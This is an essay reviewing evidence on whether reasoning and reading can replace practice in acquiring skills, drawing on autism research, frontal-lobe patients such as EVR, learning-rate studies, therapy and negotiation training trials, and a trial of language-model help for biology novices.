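Temple Grandin, an autistic professor of animal science who designs equipment for handling cattle, told Oliver Sacks that she had built up a mental library of scenes, like videotapes, of how people behaved in different circumstances. She replayed and compared them to predict what someone would do next. When machinery at a plant she had designed kept breaking down, she noticed that one man was always present and concluded that he was jealous and was sabotaging it. She had not seen the jealousy in his face, and she worked it out only after several breakdowns. A colleague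 who noticed his expression might have suspected him sooner.

### Misunderstanding on both sides

These studies treat social difficulty as something wrong with the autistic person. The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued in 2012 that much of it is a "double empathy problem": autistic and non-autistic people both fail to understand each other, but people usually attribute the failure to the autistic person. *Unique models of embodied cognition and eco-social niches* describes a similar change in research, towards treating autism as poor attunement between people rather than one person's problem.

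In 2020 Catherine Crompton and her colleagues tested the idea by having people pass a story along chains of eight. Chains of autistic people preserved as much of the story as chains of non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost more. This suggested that autistic people communicate well with one another and that the trouble comes from a mismatch between autistic and non-autistic people. But in the team's larger study of about 300 people, published in 2025, mixed chains did as well as the others. Retelling a story is also a rather easy social task, so neither result shows how people would get on in an argument or a job interview.

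The objection applies most strongly to how researchers measure success. *Conceptualising compensation in neurodevelopmental disorders* acknowledges that most studies of autistic people's adult outcomes use non-autistic standards, which may not match what autistic people want. A man with two close autistic friends and no interest in parties might get a low Vineland score without thinking he has a problem. Mismatch explains the low scores for daily living less easily, since cooking and laundry don't depend on being understood by other people.

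Even if Milton is right, the claim that social skill is a by-product of intelligence still has a problem, because it implies that very intelligent autistic people should work out how non-autistic people think and adjust to them. Milton's argument suggests that non-autistic people owe some of their apparent skill to dealing mostly with people who think as they do. A machine that thought very differently from humans would not have this advantage with any of them.

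### A man who kept his intelligence but not his judgement

EVR, known only by his initials, is one of the best-studied patients in neurology. He was a successful accountant, and *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* describes him as a happily married father of two and a leader in his community. When he was 35, doctors found a large tumour pressing on both frontal lobes. Surgeons removed it, but he was left with damage to the lower and inner parts of the lobes, which include the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. In 1985, Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio reported what happened to him after the surgery.

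Loring and Meador (2006) describe EVR's case in *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man*. He went back to work after three months, but soon left to start a building business with a former colleague whom their employer had sacked, and lost all his savings. Other employers then dismissed him for lateness and disorganisation. His wife left him, and a second marriage also ended in divorce. Yet his intelligence and memory remained above average, according to *Executive function in high-functioning autism*. He could take two hours or more to choose a restaurant, and *Economic and social values in the brain* adds that he would go through each one's seating plan and menu.

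EVR still knew how people ought to behave. In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio gave him verbal tests in which he had to think of ways to handle awkward social situations, predict their consequences and reason about moral dilemmas. He did as well as people without brain damage, or better. Damasio later wrote that after listing many possible responses to one problem, EVR remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do.

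EVR had the declarative knowledge but could not use it to run his own life, which is another reason to distrust written tests of social competence, in people or machines. Similarly, teaching autistic children theory of mind raises their test scores, but *Examining the Effectiveness of Naturalistic Social Skills Training in Developing Social Skills* notes that researchers have not shown that it improves how the children get on with people.

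But many of EVR's problems were not social. He arrived late and could not choose a restaurant, which suggests a general difficulty in making decisions. Accounts also differ on how he behaved with others. Loring and Meador write that his manners and temper remained appropriate, while the study of empathy reports that he lost respect for social conventions.

The damage may also have changed what he cared about. *Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Is Critical for Helping Others Who Are Suffering* describes a bargaining game in which other participants gave more money to a man who was suffering than to one who wasn't. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex didn't give the suffering man more, and they finished with more money as a result. They may have understood the man's suffering but felt less moved by it. A machine could be very skilled at handling people without caring about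 them at all.

### Damage before the rules are learned

EVR had 35 years to learn how to behave before his operation. Neurologists at the University of Iowa later examined two adults whose frontal lobes had suffered similar damage in infancy. A vehicle had run over one of them when she was 15 months old, and surgeons had removed a tumour from the other when he was three months old. Both recovered well at first, but as they grew up they lied, stole and attacked people, could not keep jobs, and neglected their children.

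Their scores on tests of general ability were in the normal range, but unlike EVR they also did badly on social problems posed in words. They thought of few ways to resolve a conflict. They judged moral dilemmas mainly by how to avoid punishment, as children of about ten do. The same researchers had studied more than 25 patients whose damage occurred in adulthood, and those patients generally did not steal or become violent.

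Both patients had grown up in stable homes with attentive parents, and their siblings had turned out well, so neglect is an unlikely explanation. The damage seems to have kept them from learning what their families taught them. In a gambling game, they kept choosing cards that paid well at once but lost more in the long run, while healthy people learned to avoid them. People who can't learn from the results of practice gain little from it. With only two patients, neither highly intelligent, the evidence can't show how far exceptional reasoning might have made up for the damage.

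### Sociable people with low IQs

Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition, comes close to the reverse pattern. Most people with it have a mild or moderate intellectual disability, but many speak fluently and are unusually eager to talk to strangers. However, many find it hard to keep friends, and their trust in strangers makes them easy to exploit. Helen Tager-Flusberg and Kate Sullivan found in 2000 that children with the syndrome did no better on false-belief tasks than other children with intellectual disabilities. The condition shows that people can be warm and eager for company without a high IQ, but it does not show whether they can also be socially competent.

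K.M., another patient Loring and Meador describe, is a better example of social success without a high IQ. A head injury at 16 had left him with severe epilepsy and a violent temper. When he was 27, the surgeon Wilder Penfield removed about a third of his frontal lobes. His IQ was 83 before the operation and 94 two months later, though the second test may have been easier. Six years after the operation, he was among the more popular people in his village. Penfield had removed tissue that was already diseased, which may be why K.M. improved while EVR declined.

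### How much practice these people had

Nearly all of these people had spent years among others. EVR had worked with colleagues for much of his adult life, and the autistic adults in Otsuka's study were between 18 and 53. Their difficulties are therefore evidence against the by-product claim but can't be used to test the no-practice claim. They are also evidence against the view that practice alone is enough, because years of it had not given these people ordinary social skills.

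The autistic participants may have had less useful practice than their ages suggest. Tillmann and colleagues propose that social difficulties reduce a person's chances to learn. A boy whose classmates stop inviting him to their houses loses practice, and if nobody tells him why, he gets no useful feedback either. Livingston and colleagues raise the possibility that early social success gave the high compensators a better setting for developing the abilities that IQ tests measure. Neither team counted social encounters or recorded what feedback people received, so their results can't show whether a more intelligent autistic teenager needs less practice.

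Grandin's account suggests how reasoning might reduce the need for practice without removing it. She could learn more from a scene by replaying it many times in her memory than someone who forgot it could, but she first had to see how people behaved. A reader of novels and memoirs could study scenes in the same way, although the writer has usually named emotions, such as jealousy, that Grandin had to infer.

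## Learning practical skills from written instructions

In training studies, researchers can often measure how much practice each learner gets, because they control or record what she reads, how often she attempts a task and how well she does. Researchers could not do this in the clinical studies. Most of the training studies concern algebra, darts or laboratory work, so they are better evidence about skill in general than about getting on with people.

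### From a stated rule to a fluent skill

In their 1967 book *Human Performance*, the psychologists Paul Fitts and Michael Posner divided skill learning into cognitive, associative and autonomous stages. In the cognitive stage, a pupil learning to pull away in a manual car recites the instructor's rule to herself, lifts the clutch pedal, remembers the accelerator too late and stalls. In the associative stage, she recites less, begins to link a particular vibration or engine note with a particular foot movement, and stalls less often. In the autonomous stage, she pulls away while talking to a passenger and hardly notices doing it.

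In 1982 the psychologist John Anderson proposed a mechanism for these changes. At first the pupil stores the instructor's sentence as a fact and follows it with the same general ability she uses to follow a recipe. She has to recall each step before she takes it, which is slow and takes so much attention that she may forget to check the mirror. As she carries out the steps, she forms specific rules, such as "if I am pulling away and the engine note drops, press the accelerator", which she can apply without recalling the sentence. Steps that regularly follow one another merge, so that both feet move together. Further practice strengthens the rules that succeed and adjusts when they apply. Eventually she may be unable to state the instruction she began with.

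On Anderson's account, the sentence is useful because it saves the pupil from discovering the rule by stalling. But the specific rules form only when she acts, so rereading the sentence would not produce them. A much faster mind might not need them. If she could recall every step in a hundredth of a second, the slowness of the first stage would hardly matter, though she would still have to feel when the clutch begins to grip. Collins similarly thought that a fast enough calculator could ride a bicycle by formula.

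A rival account, the instance theory of automatization, leaves more room for reading. According to this theory, people become fluent because they have stored so many cases that remembering is quicker than working out the answer. *Ability to Consolidate Instances as a Proxy for the Association Among Reading* tested ten- and eleven-year-olds on a new task that they could solve by working through a procedure or, after practice, by remembering particular cases. If the theory is right, some of the stored cases could come from books, provided that they resemble the situations the reader will face and include the details she needs to recognise those situations.

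### How much practice learners need after a lesson

In 2023 Kenneth Koedinger, a cognitive psychologist at Carnegie Mellon, and his colleagues published *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, which analysed 1.3 million answers by nearly 7,000 students. The students, from primary school to college, used educational software that covered mathematics, science, language or computer science and gave immediate feedback. Although they had usually had a lecture or a reading first, they answered only about 65% of questions correctly on their first attempt at a typical skill.

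The researchers measured progress in log odds. If *p* is the chance of a correct answer, its log odds are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), so 65% is 0.62 and 80% is 1.39. Log odds allow for the fact that going from 90% to 95% is harder than going from 50% to 55%. Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, summarise how many attempts students needed to reach 80%, which the original study treated as mastery:

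| Student | Attempts needed to reach 80% |
|---|---|
| Typical student | 7 |
| Starts at the 25th percentile (about 55% correct) | 13 |
| Starts at the 75th percentile (about 75% correct) | 4 |
| Learns at the 25th percentile rate | 8 |
| Learns at the 75th percentile rate | 7 |

Students started at very different levels but gained nearly the same amount from each attempt. Koedinger told The Hechinger Report that students start and finish in different places but progress at the same rate. If clever students had needed much less practice because they learned more from every attempt, the last two rows of the table would have been far apart. Taken at face value, this result counts against the claim that intelligence greatly reduces the practice a learner needs.

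However, the students' first answers came after the lesson. In *Critique of Paper*, the mathematics teacher Justin Skycak objects that a high first score may therefore reflect fast learning from the lesson as well as earlier knowledge. He compares a student who starts at 75% and reaches 80% after three or four questions with one who starts at 55% and needs 13. The first gains 0.29 log odds in about 3.5 attempts and the second gains 1.19 in 13, so both have a "learning rate" of 0.08 or 0.09 per attempt, although most teachers would say that the first student learned faster.

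This objection matters a great deal to the claim that intelligence reduces the need for practice. If the head start came from better schooling, a faster learner saves about one attempt in eight, but if it came from understanding the lesson better, that understanding could save nine out of 13. The study can't separate these explanations without data on what the students could do before the lesson. The software also recorded only the students' answers, not their IQs. Even the students who started well needed some practice.

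Skycak describes a much larger reduction in practice. He taught calculus to an exceptionally able boy for an hour each weekend, and the boy solved about 400 problems in a year. Five pupils in Skycak's accelerated school class solved about 4,000 each. On the same examination, the boy got the top grade of 5 and the class averaged 3.6. This is one teacher's recollection of one pupil, and the count of 400 problems leaves out the practice the boy got from discussing mathematics with him every week for the previous three years. But conversation alone can't easily explain a tenfold difference, and we can infer little about people like him from averages over the middle half of students.

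The finding that students learn at similar rates is also less secure than it first appeared. Lee and colleagues fitted the same statistical model to 26 of the 27 original datasets, but in one analysis used only each student's first ten attempts at a skill. In the 20 datasets where this was possible, the estimated spread in learning rates typically rose by 118%, while the spread in starting knowledge hardly changed.

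This may be partly because the model uses straight lines, while learning is usually fastest at the beginning. In *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education*, for example, Chinese pupils identified 65.6% of pitches correctly on their first practice, 70.4% on their fifth and 72.7% on their thirtieth. A line from the first practice to the fifth rises by 1.2 percentage points per attempt, but a line from the first to the thirtieth rises by only about 0.24. Two pupils who learned identically would therefore seem to learn at very different rates if one stopped after five attempts and the other continued to thirty. Mixing short and long records can distort comparisons between students in either direction.

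The 118% increase is less dramatic than it sounds because the average learning rate also rose. By a rough calculation from the typical values, a student at the 75th percentile learns about 1.5 times as fast as one at the 25th in the full data, and about 1.8 times as fast in the first ten attempts. Lee and colleagues don't claim that either estimate is correct, and they leave open how much students differ.

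Later studies repeated the original result without settling this problem. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali (2024), in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, found similarly small differences among more than 15,000 students in six mathematics topics. They work for the company that makes the tutoring software, and they used the same model. Koedinger, Blaser and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not*, found that college chemistry students with weak mathematics started lower but learned at almost the same rate as the others. The software offered help with the mathematics whenever a student needed it, which the researchers think probably had a strong influence on learning rates. Good hints may replace some of the reasoning that able students would otherwise do themselves. People rarely get hints during an argument, so differences in reasoning might matter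 more there.

### Doing, reading and watching

*Learning is Not a Spectator Sport* (Koedinger, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2015) compared practice with reading and watching in a free online psychology course. Everyone had access to video lectures, and students could also register for readings and interactive exercises, which gave hints and explained mistakes. Of the 27,720 people who enrolled, 1,154 took the final exam. The average score was 65.7% for the 939 who had registered for the additional material and 56.9% for the 215 who hadn't.

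The students chose whether to register, and those who did were better prepared. Among everyone who took the test at the start of the course, they averaged 8.6 out of 20, compared with 5.8 for the rest. Because of this difference, the researchers also looked at how students used the course. They estimated that doing one standard deviation more exercises raised learning over six times as much as one standard deviation more watching or reading. To look for cause and effect, they used software that tests which causal patterns fit a set of correlations, but it can't rule out that more determined students both did more exercises and learned more in other ways.

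Answering questions evidently helps even with book knowledge. But a student could write her own questions and check her answers in the textbook, and a machine could do the same with everything it reads. This is practice in the ordinary sense, but it requires only text. It works for facts about psychology because the textbook contains the right answers, whereas a person can't look up whether her apology would have worked.

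People are also poor judges of what they have learned by watching. Kardas and O'Brien (2018), in *Easier Seen Than Done*, ran six experiments with 2,225 people. In one, which they describe in an article for the Association of American Universities, 193 students watched a video of an expert throwing a dart, either once or 20 times, and then threw darts themselves. O'Brien said in an interview carried by the radio station WUWM (2019) that repeated viewing made the students more confident of hitting the bullseye but had no effect on their throws. Kardas and O'Brien found the same illusion with the moonwalk and an online game. In another experiment, people who had watched a juggler became less sure of themselves once they held the pins.

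The dart experiment is a weak test of instruction, because the students watched the same few seconds of video again and again. After the first few viewings, even an intelligent student had little left to learn from it. A coach who explained the grip might have helped more. The experiment is better evidence that confidence after watching is a poor sign of skill. Feeling ready to handle a difficult employee after reading a book on management may be a poor sign of skill too.

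### Practising in thought

Mental practice is the closest people come to practising by reasoning alone. For example, a gymnast might lie still and imagine a vault from the run-up to the landing. Sports psychologists have tested mental practice many times, usually by comparing people who rehearse a movement in their heads with people who do an unrelated task.

An earlier meta-analysis, summarised in *The Representation of Motor (Inter)action, States of Action, and Learning*, found that mental practice improved performance by 0.53 standard deviations and physical practice by 0.78. Toth, McNeill and colleagues (2020) revisited the question after 24 years in *Does mental practice still enhance performance?*, but reviews report their result differently. *Sport psychology and performance meta-analyses* gives a correlation of 0.24 between mental practice and performance, from 37 studies, while *Mapping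 50 Years of Sport Psychology–Performance Meta-Analyses* gives 0.13. For two groups of equal size, a difference of *d* standard deviations corresponds to a correlation of *d* / √(*d*² + 4), so the earlier 0.53 becomes about 0.26. The newer estimate is therefore either about the same as the old one or half as large, depending on which review is right.

In *The comparison between motor imagery and verbal rehearsal on the learning*, 30 adults first performed a sequence of six foot movements, so they had a real movement to remember during the training that followed. For the next five weeks, ten of them imagined making the movements, ten silently named the foot positions, and ten did neither. Those who imagined the movements improved their speed significantly more than those who did neither. Naming the positions also seemed to help, but less clearly.

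That earlier experience may be important, because some researchers found that mental practice did not help people who had never tried the task. An experienced gymnast can imagine how the springboard will feel because she has felt it, but a beginner may imagine it wrongly and rehearse the mistake. Mental practice can't correct her, because the imagined board behaves as she expects. She would gain more if she imagined it more accurately, so a far better reasoner might get more from thought than gymnasts do, but only if it already knew enough about springboards. Machines can also practise in simulations, but these also require enough knowledge of the real task.

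Mental practice also seems to help mainly with the specific procedure rehearsed. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of selected motor learning principles in physiotherapy* pooled five studies, with 241 participants, of mental practice for procedures in physiotherapy and medicine. People who used it did 0.43 standard deviations better on the procedures they had trained for. Two of the studies also tested whether the improvement carried over to a different situation. The pooled gain was 0.20 standard deviations, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true effect could have been large or even negative. Rehearsing for a difficult conversation depends on this kind of transfer, because conversations seldom go the same way twice.

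### What scientists leave out of their papers

Scientific papers are a favourable case for learning from text, because scientists write them partly so that others can repeat their work, and their readers are already experts. In the early 1970s Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had recently announced the device, and several articles described how to build one. Collins found that nobody succeeded using published sources alone. Every team that built a working laser had been in personal contact with people who had already done so, through visits, telephone calls or staff who moved between laboratories.

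Some of the missing information was knowledge that nobody knew they had. For example, the wire from the capacitor to one of the electrodes had to be short, but builders did not at first realise that its length mattered. Someone who copied a working laser got a short wire without thinking about it, while someone who worked from a circuit diagram might make the wire too long. Once people understood the problem, they could explain it in a sentence. A very good physicist might also have worked it out from electrical theory, so Collins's finding shows that the papers were incomplete, not that the skill could not be written down. His sample was also small, and a laboratory in the 1970s had far fewer documents to consult than a reader has today.

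A larger project found similar gaps in cancer research. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. The team managed to repeat 50 experiments from 23 of the papers. The original papers didn't describe any of the 193 experiments in enough detail for the team to design a protocol, so they had to ask the original researchers. Many were helpful, but for about a third of the experiments they gave no help or never replied. The data needed to calculate the size of the original effects was publicly available for only four experiments.

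For an attempt to work from the published text alone, the relevant figure is zero out of 193. The figure of 50 out of 193 doesn't measure how much a reader can learn from papers, because the 50 depended on help from the authors, and cost and slow suppliers also stopped some of the work. Many of the missing details were ones the authors could supply when asked, such as which reagent they had used. An exceptional reader might work out some of these from related papers, but she can't deduce which of two suitable reagents a laboratory happened to buy.

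Written answers from the authors did not remove every difficulty either. Other scientists reviewed each protocol in advance, but the team still had to change most of them once laboratory work began. *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* describes what happened to 11 papers whose replications the project never completed. Some ended because of ordinary technical trouble or unforeseen problems with the method. Someone who had memorized the protocol would still have discovered these problems only by trying the experiment, as the team did.

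### Novices with a language model in the laboratory

A book can't answer when an experiment goes wrong, but a language model can.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much language models help beginners with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, each participant could spend up to 39 four-hour sessions on a set of biology tasks, making as many attempts as they liked. Participants received safety training and a goal for each task, but no protocol or human guidance.

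Four people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, as did five with only the internet (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could detect only a very large difference. The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. Even that difference fell just short of statistical significance, but the group also succeeded about six days sooner and with fewer attempts.

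Hong and colleagues then combined the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results, and estimated that using a language model multiplies a novice's chance of completing a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). If 20 novices in 100 would succeed with the internet alone, the best guess is that 28 would succeed with a language model, but the number could be anywhere from 15 to 52. The trial used models from mid-2025, and current ones are considerably more capable, so the benefit may now be larger.

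Before the trial, language models had already outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. The models' knowledge did not make novices competent technicians, partly because the models sometimes gave wrong details and partly because the novices had to do the physical work themselves. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most useful resource, above any single language model. This is compatible with Kardas and O'Brien's results, because the participants could try a technique right after watching it. The trial does not show what a model could do if it controlled the equipment itself.

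The study also offers a little evidence on whether more intelligent people need less practice. Among people who had only the internet, those who scored higher on nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at growing cells. The pattern in the other group was similar but not statistically significant. Reasoning ability apparently helped people learn a manual procedure from public sources, but the researchers did not report whether it reduced the number of attempts they needed.

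### When memorising is enough

In 2015 the New Zealander Nigel Richards beat native speakers to win the French-language world Scrabble championship, although he could not speak French. He had reportedly spent about nine weeks memorising the words allowed in the game. In 2024 he won the Spanish-language championship in the same way.

Richards was already one of the best Scrabble players in history and had won the English-language world championship three times. He knew how to find words in a jumble of letters, when to save a useful tile and how to block an opponent. Almost all he lacked was a list of words, which a book can supply in full. His success fits Pavese's view that instructions work when they break a task down into things the reader can already do. Memory replaced practice in the new language, but his success also depended on many years of practice at the same game.

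Stated rules can succeed where practice has failed. In a small experiment reported in *Instruction consisting of a rule and set of examples and nonexamples*, four students tried to learn a concept by practice before they received any explanation. Three used up all their practice trials without mastering it, and two of them seemed to be guessing. Instruction with a rule and examples then taught the concept. Practice helps only if learners can work out what their mistakes have in common, and being told the rule may spare them that work.

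A system that already dealt well with people might learn the customs of a new profession as Richards learned French words. It could read that surgeons expect blunt answers, or that a certain client never discusses money before lunch, and act on that in its first meeting. A system that had never dealt with anyone would be like someone who had memorised the French word list but never played Scrabble.

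## Learning to deal with people by reading, watching and practising

Psychotherapy is a good test of how far people can learn a social skill from a book. Many therapies have detailed manuals, and researchers can record therapists' conversations and rate how well they follow the method. The therapists in these studies were in much the same position as Richards when he took up French Scrabble, because they already knew how to talk to people in distress and only had to learn a particular method.

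### Therapy manuals, websites and supervision

In *We Don't Train in Vain*, Sholomskas, Syracuse-Siewert and colleagues (2005) trained 78 clinicians in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps patients notice and change the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going. Most of the clinicians' patients had drug or alcohol problems. All the clinicians received a manual. Of these, 27 had nothing else, 24 could also use a training website, and 27 also attended a seminar and then worked on cases under supervision. Afterwards the clinicians demonstrated the main techniques in role plays, and independent raters scored how closely they kept to the method and how skilfully they used it.

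The supervised group scored 0.83 standard deviations higher for skill than the group with only the manual, according to *Using Technology to Train Clinicians in Evidence-Based Treatment*, a review of 24 training studies. If the scores were normally distributed, the average supervised clinician did better than about 80% of those who had only read the manual. Because the groups were small, the true advantage of supervision could be from about 0.3 to 1.4 standard deviations, and the website group's advantage of 0.38 over the manual group could be due to chance.

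The researchers did not assign the clinicians to groups at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. The supervised clinicians got both a teacher's explanations and comments on their work, and the study can't show which of these helped. It also doesn't show that the manual was useless, because every group had one.

Clinicians show much larger gains from reading when researchers measure their knowledge. In a 2011 trial by Dimeff and colleagues, 43 clinicians read a manual on teaching patients to tolerate distress, and 42 took a control course. The readers scored 2.78 standard deviations higher on a written test. In a 2012 trial by Bennett-Levy and colleagues, 49 professionals took an online CBT course. Half also had support by telephone or Skype, but they knew little more at the end than those without it.

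Support made more difference when researchers rated what clinicians did. Rakovshik and colleagues (2016) gave some therapists an online CBT course with a worksheet and others the same course with supervision over Skype. Ruzek and colleagues (2014) trained clinicians in the US veterans' health service, some with telephone consultation and some without, and tested how well they motivated an actor playing a patient.

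| Trial | Comparison | Measure | Difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimeff 2011 | Manual against control course | Knowledge | 2.78 |
| Bennett-Levy 2012 | Online course with and without support | Knowledge | 0.15 (not significant) |
| Sholomskas 2005 | Supervision and seminar against manual alone | Performance | 0.83 |
| Rakovshik 2016 | Online course with supervision or with worksheet | Performance | 0.71 |
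| Ruzek 2014 | Online course with and without consultation | Performance | 0.67 |

These trials suggest that clinicians can learn by themselves what a therapy involves, but conduct it better after someone has discussed their work with them. The evidence isn't strong, since the review rates 18 of its 24 studies as poor. The only study it rates as good also suggests that people can learn more alone than this. Students with a month's access to internet training scored 0.90 standard deviations higher in a 20-minute role play than students still waiting for it. The clinicians in Ruzek's study also improved with the online course alone, by 0.70 standard deviations compared with usual training.

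Computer training may teach some of what a manual leaves out. In a small trial from 2006, Sholomskas and Kathleen Carroll gave 13 clinicians a manual and another 12 the same manual with a training program on CD-ROM. The group with the program scored 0.90 standard deviations higher for skill, about the same advantage as supervision gave in the earlier study. But when Larson and colleagues compared a web course with a manual among 127 addiction counsellors in 2013, similar numbers in each group reached a passing score on the main skills.

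Brief active training doesn't guarantee large gains either. *Training and Consultation to Promote Implementation of an Empirically Supported Treatment* describes a trial in which 115 community therapists attended one of three one-day workshops: a routine one, a computer version of it, or one that emphasised active learning. All three groups made only limited gains in knowledge and skill.

### Coaching in motivational interviewing

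Motivational interviewing is closer to persuasion than most therapies are. A counsellor who wants a patient to stop drinking avoids arguing with him and tries to draw out his own reasons for stopping. Its founder, William Miller, and his colleagues tested ways of teaching it to 140 licensed professionals who treated addiction. In Miller, Yahne and colleagues (2004), *A randomized trial of methods to help clinicians learn motivational interviewing*, chance decided which of five kinds of training each person received:

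- a workshop only
- a workshop and feedback on their practice
- a workshop and individual coaching
- a workshop, feedback and coaching
- a place on a waiting list, with materials for training themselves

Miller and colleagues analysed recordings of the professionals' counselling before the training, just after it, and 4, 8 and 12 months later. All four groups that attended a workshop gained more than the people who trained themselves. Miller and Moyers later wrote that coaching, feedback or both improved skill further. The study by Miller and colleagues is better evidence than the Sholomskas study because the researchers assigned people at random and followed them for a year.

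Coaching may help because patients can hide their reactions, so a counsellor may think a session went well when it didn't. A coach who listens to a recording of the session can point to the question that made a patient stop talking. The coach doesn't have to be present and could give the feedback in writing, but it has to be about something the counsellor did.

The published results are averages across clinicians, so they can't show whether the cleverest ones needed less coaching. A clinician who reasons well might notice more in her own recordings, but none of the trials tested this.

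### Four ways to teach negotiation

Negotiation has a clearer measure of success than therapy, because researchers can score the agreement. Suppose an employer and a job candidate are bargaining over salary and starting date. The candidate gets 80 points for their ideal salary and 20 for their ideal date, while the employer gets 20 for its ideal salary and 80 for its ideal date. Each gets 50 points if they split the difference on both issues, but 80 if the employer gives way on salary and the candidate gives way on the date.

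A book can explain in one sentence that negotiators should give way on what matters less to them in return for what matters more. To apply this, a job candidate has to find out what the employer cares about, which the employer may have reasons to hide.

*Learning Negotiation Skills* (Nadler, Thompson and Van Boven, 2003) tested four ways of teaching people to negotiate and compared them with a baseline group that learned from experience alone. One group studied principles. Another received feedback after negotiating, in the form of information about the other side. The third compared cases to find what they had in common, and the fourth watched other people negotiate.

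Nadler and colleagues report that people who watched others or compared cases reached agreements that were better for both sides than those of the baseline group. The results of the groups that studied principles or received feedback did not differ significantly from those of any other group, so the experiment doesn't show that studying principles is useless.

The people who watched improved most but were the least able to explain what had helped them. Nadler and colleagues conclude that they had acquired tacit knowledge. If skilled negotiators often struggle to explain their skill too, a reader might learn more from a transcript of their negotiations than from their advice, because the transcript records what they said and when, even if they never noticed it themselves.

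The results from the group that compared cases give more support to the claim that reading can replace practice. Negotiators wrote essays about the task, and the understanding they showed strongly predicted their performance in this group but predicted little in the other groups. People can apparently use knowledge that they can also put into words, at least when they have worked it out from examples, and a book can easily print two cases side by side for readers to compare.

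Watching helped these negotiators but not the students who watched a dart player, perhaps because negotiating mostly involves saying things any adult can already say. An observer who hears someone offer two packages and ask which is better can make the same offer the next day, but she can't learn how hard to throw a dart by watching someone else throw one.

Van Boven and Thompson (2003), in *A Look into the Mind of the Negotiator*, studied how negotiators understood their task. Training through experience was more likely than instruction to give people an understanding like that of negotiators who had reached the best possible settlements. Yet some novices also reached those settlements, and their understanding resembled that of people who had completed ten weeks of training through experience, though the trained group's was more abstract. Some people may therefore need very little practice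 at this task. However, the novices had presumably bargained before, and the researchers compared how people understood the task, not how well they would do in their next negotiation.

### Knowing what to do and doing it

Many autistic children attend groups that teach social skills, such as how to join a conversation. These programmes usually combine explanation with some rehearsal, so they give instruction a better chance of working than a book alone would. *Efficacy of group social skills interventions for youth with autism spectrum disorder* (Gates, Kang and Lerner, 2017) pooled 19 randomised trials. Participants improved by an average of 0.51 standard deviations compared with control groups.

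The size of the benefit depended on how it was measured. The gain was 0.92 standard deviations in young people's own reports, 0.58 on tests and tasks, 0.47 in parents' reports and 0.40 in observers' ratings. Teachers' reports showed no significant gain. Parents usually know their child attended a programme and may hope to see results, whereas teachers are more likely to judge how the child behaves in an ordinary classroom.

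Gates and colleagues then divided the young people's own reports into two kinds. Social knowledge, or what they said they had learned about skilled behaviour, rose by 1.15 standard deviations. Social performance, or what they said they actually did, rose by only 0.28, which could easily be chance. The same people reported both, so a general wish to please the researchers doesn't readily explain the gap. But a child who has just spent weeks hearing how to join a conversation may report having learned it simply because she remembers the lesson.

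Like EVR, these young people knew rules that they did not clearly use. They may have been too anxious to use a rule, or failed to recognise when it applied. Some may not have wanted to use it.

Other reviews make the average benefit uncertain. *A Systematic Review of Group Social Skills Interventions, and Meta-analysis of Outcomes* (Wolstencroft, Robinson and colleagues, 2018) found large gains on one questionnaire and moderate gains on another, but parents had filled in both. *A Systematic Review of Implicit Versus Explicit Social Skills Group Programs* (Afsharnejad, Whitehorne-Smith and colleagues, 2024) pooled 49 trials. The reviewers saw signs that trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished, and the overall effect disappeared once they adjusted for this. Small effects remained in reports from parents, researchers and the young people. The reviewers found no evidence that stating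 rules works better or worse than letting children pick them up.

An earlier review of five trials, with 196 participants of average or above-average intelligence, found a hint of the opposite pattern. *What do Cochrane systematic reviews say about interventions for autism spectrum disorders?* reports that groups improved the quality of participants' friendships by 0.41 standard deviations, while the change in their ability to recognise emotions, which only two of the trials tested, could have been due to chance. But a group brings together children who might like one another, so a child could make a friend there without becoming more skilled.

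The young people's own reports therefore show the gap between knowing and doing more clearly than the literature as a whole does. Some autistic adolescents seem to compensate by reasoning, but the groups show that giving people a rule doesn't reliably lead them to follow it.

### Reading fiction

A novel can show what each person in a quarrel is thinking, which people in real quarrels rarely reveal. If this gives readers a kind of social experience, fiction might teach what manuals leave out.

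In 2013 the psychologists David Kidd and Emanuele Castano reported that people who had just read a short piece of literary fiction did better on tests of theory of mind than people who had read popular fiction, non-fiction or nothing. Other researchers repeated the work and did not find the benefit. David Dodell-Feder and Diana Tamir in 2018, and Lena Wimmer and colleagues in 2024, combined many experiments in meta-analyses and concluded that reading fiction has a small positive effect on average.

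A single short passage is a poor test of what someone might learn from hundreds of novels. But a lifetime of reading is hard to study because people choose whether to read. Those who read a lot may have started with a better understanding of others, and they also tend to know more words. Scores on Hendel and Brysbaert's emotion tests correlated with recognising authors' names, but hardly at all with how well people said they got on with others. A novelist's description of jealousy may help a reader choose the word "jealous" in a test without helping her calm a jealous colleague.

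### Years of practice without improvement

Practice is not enough to make therapists better every year, even though they spend most of their working day talking with patients. In a 2016 study that followed therapists over several years, Simon Goldberg and colleagues found that patients' results got very slightly worse on average as their therapists gained experience.

One likely reason is poor feedback. A patient who recovers might have recovered anyway, and one who is getting worse may stop coming without saying why. Experienced therapists may also receive harder cases, or they may have learned most of what they could before the study began. The result applies to qualified professionals, so beginners may still learn from their first hundred patients.

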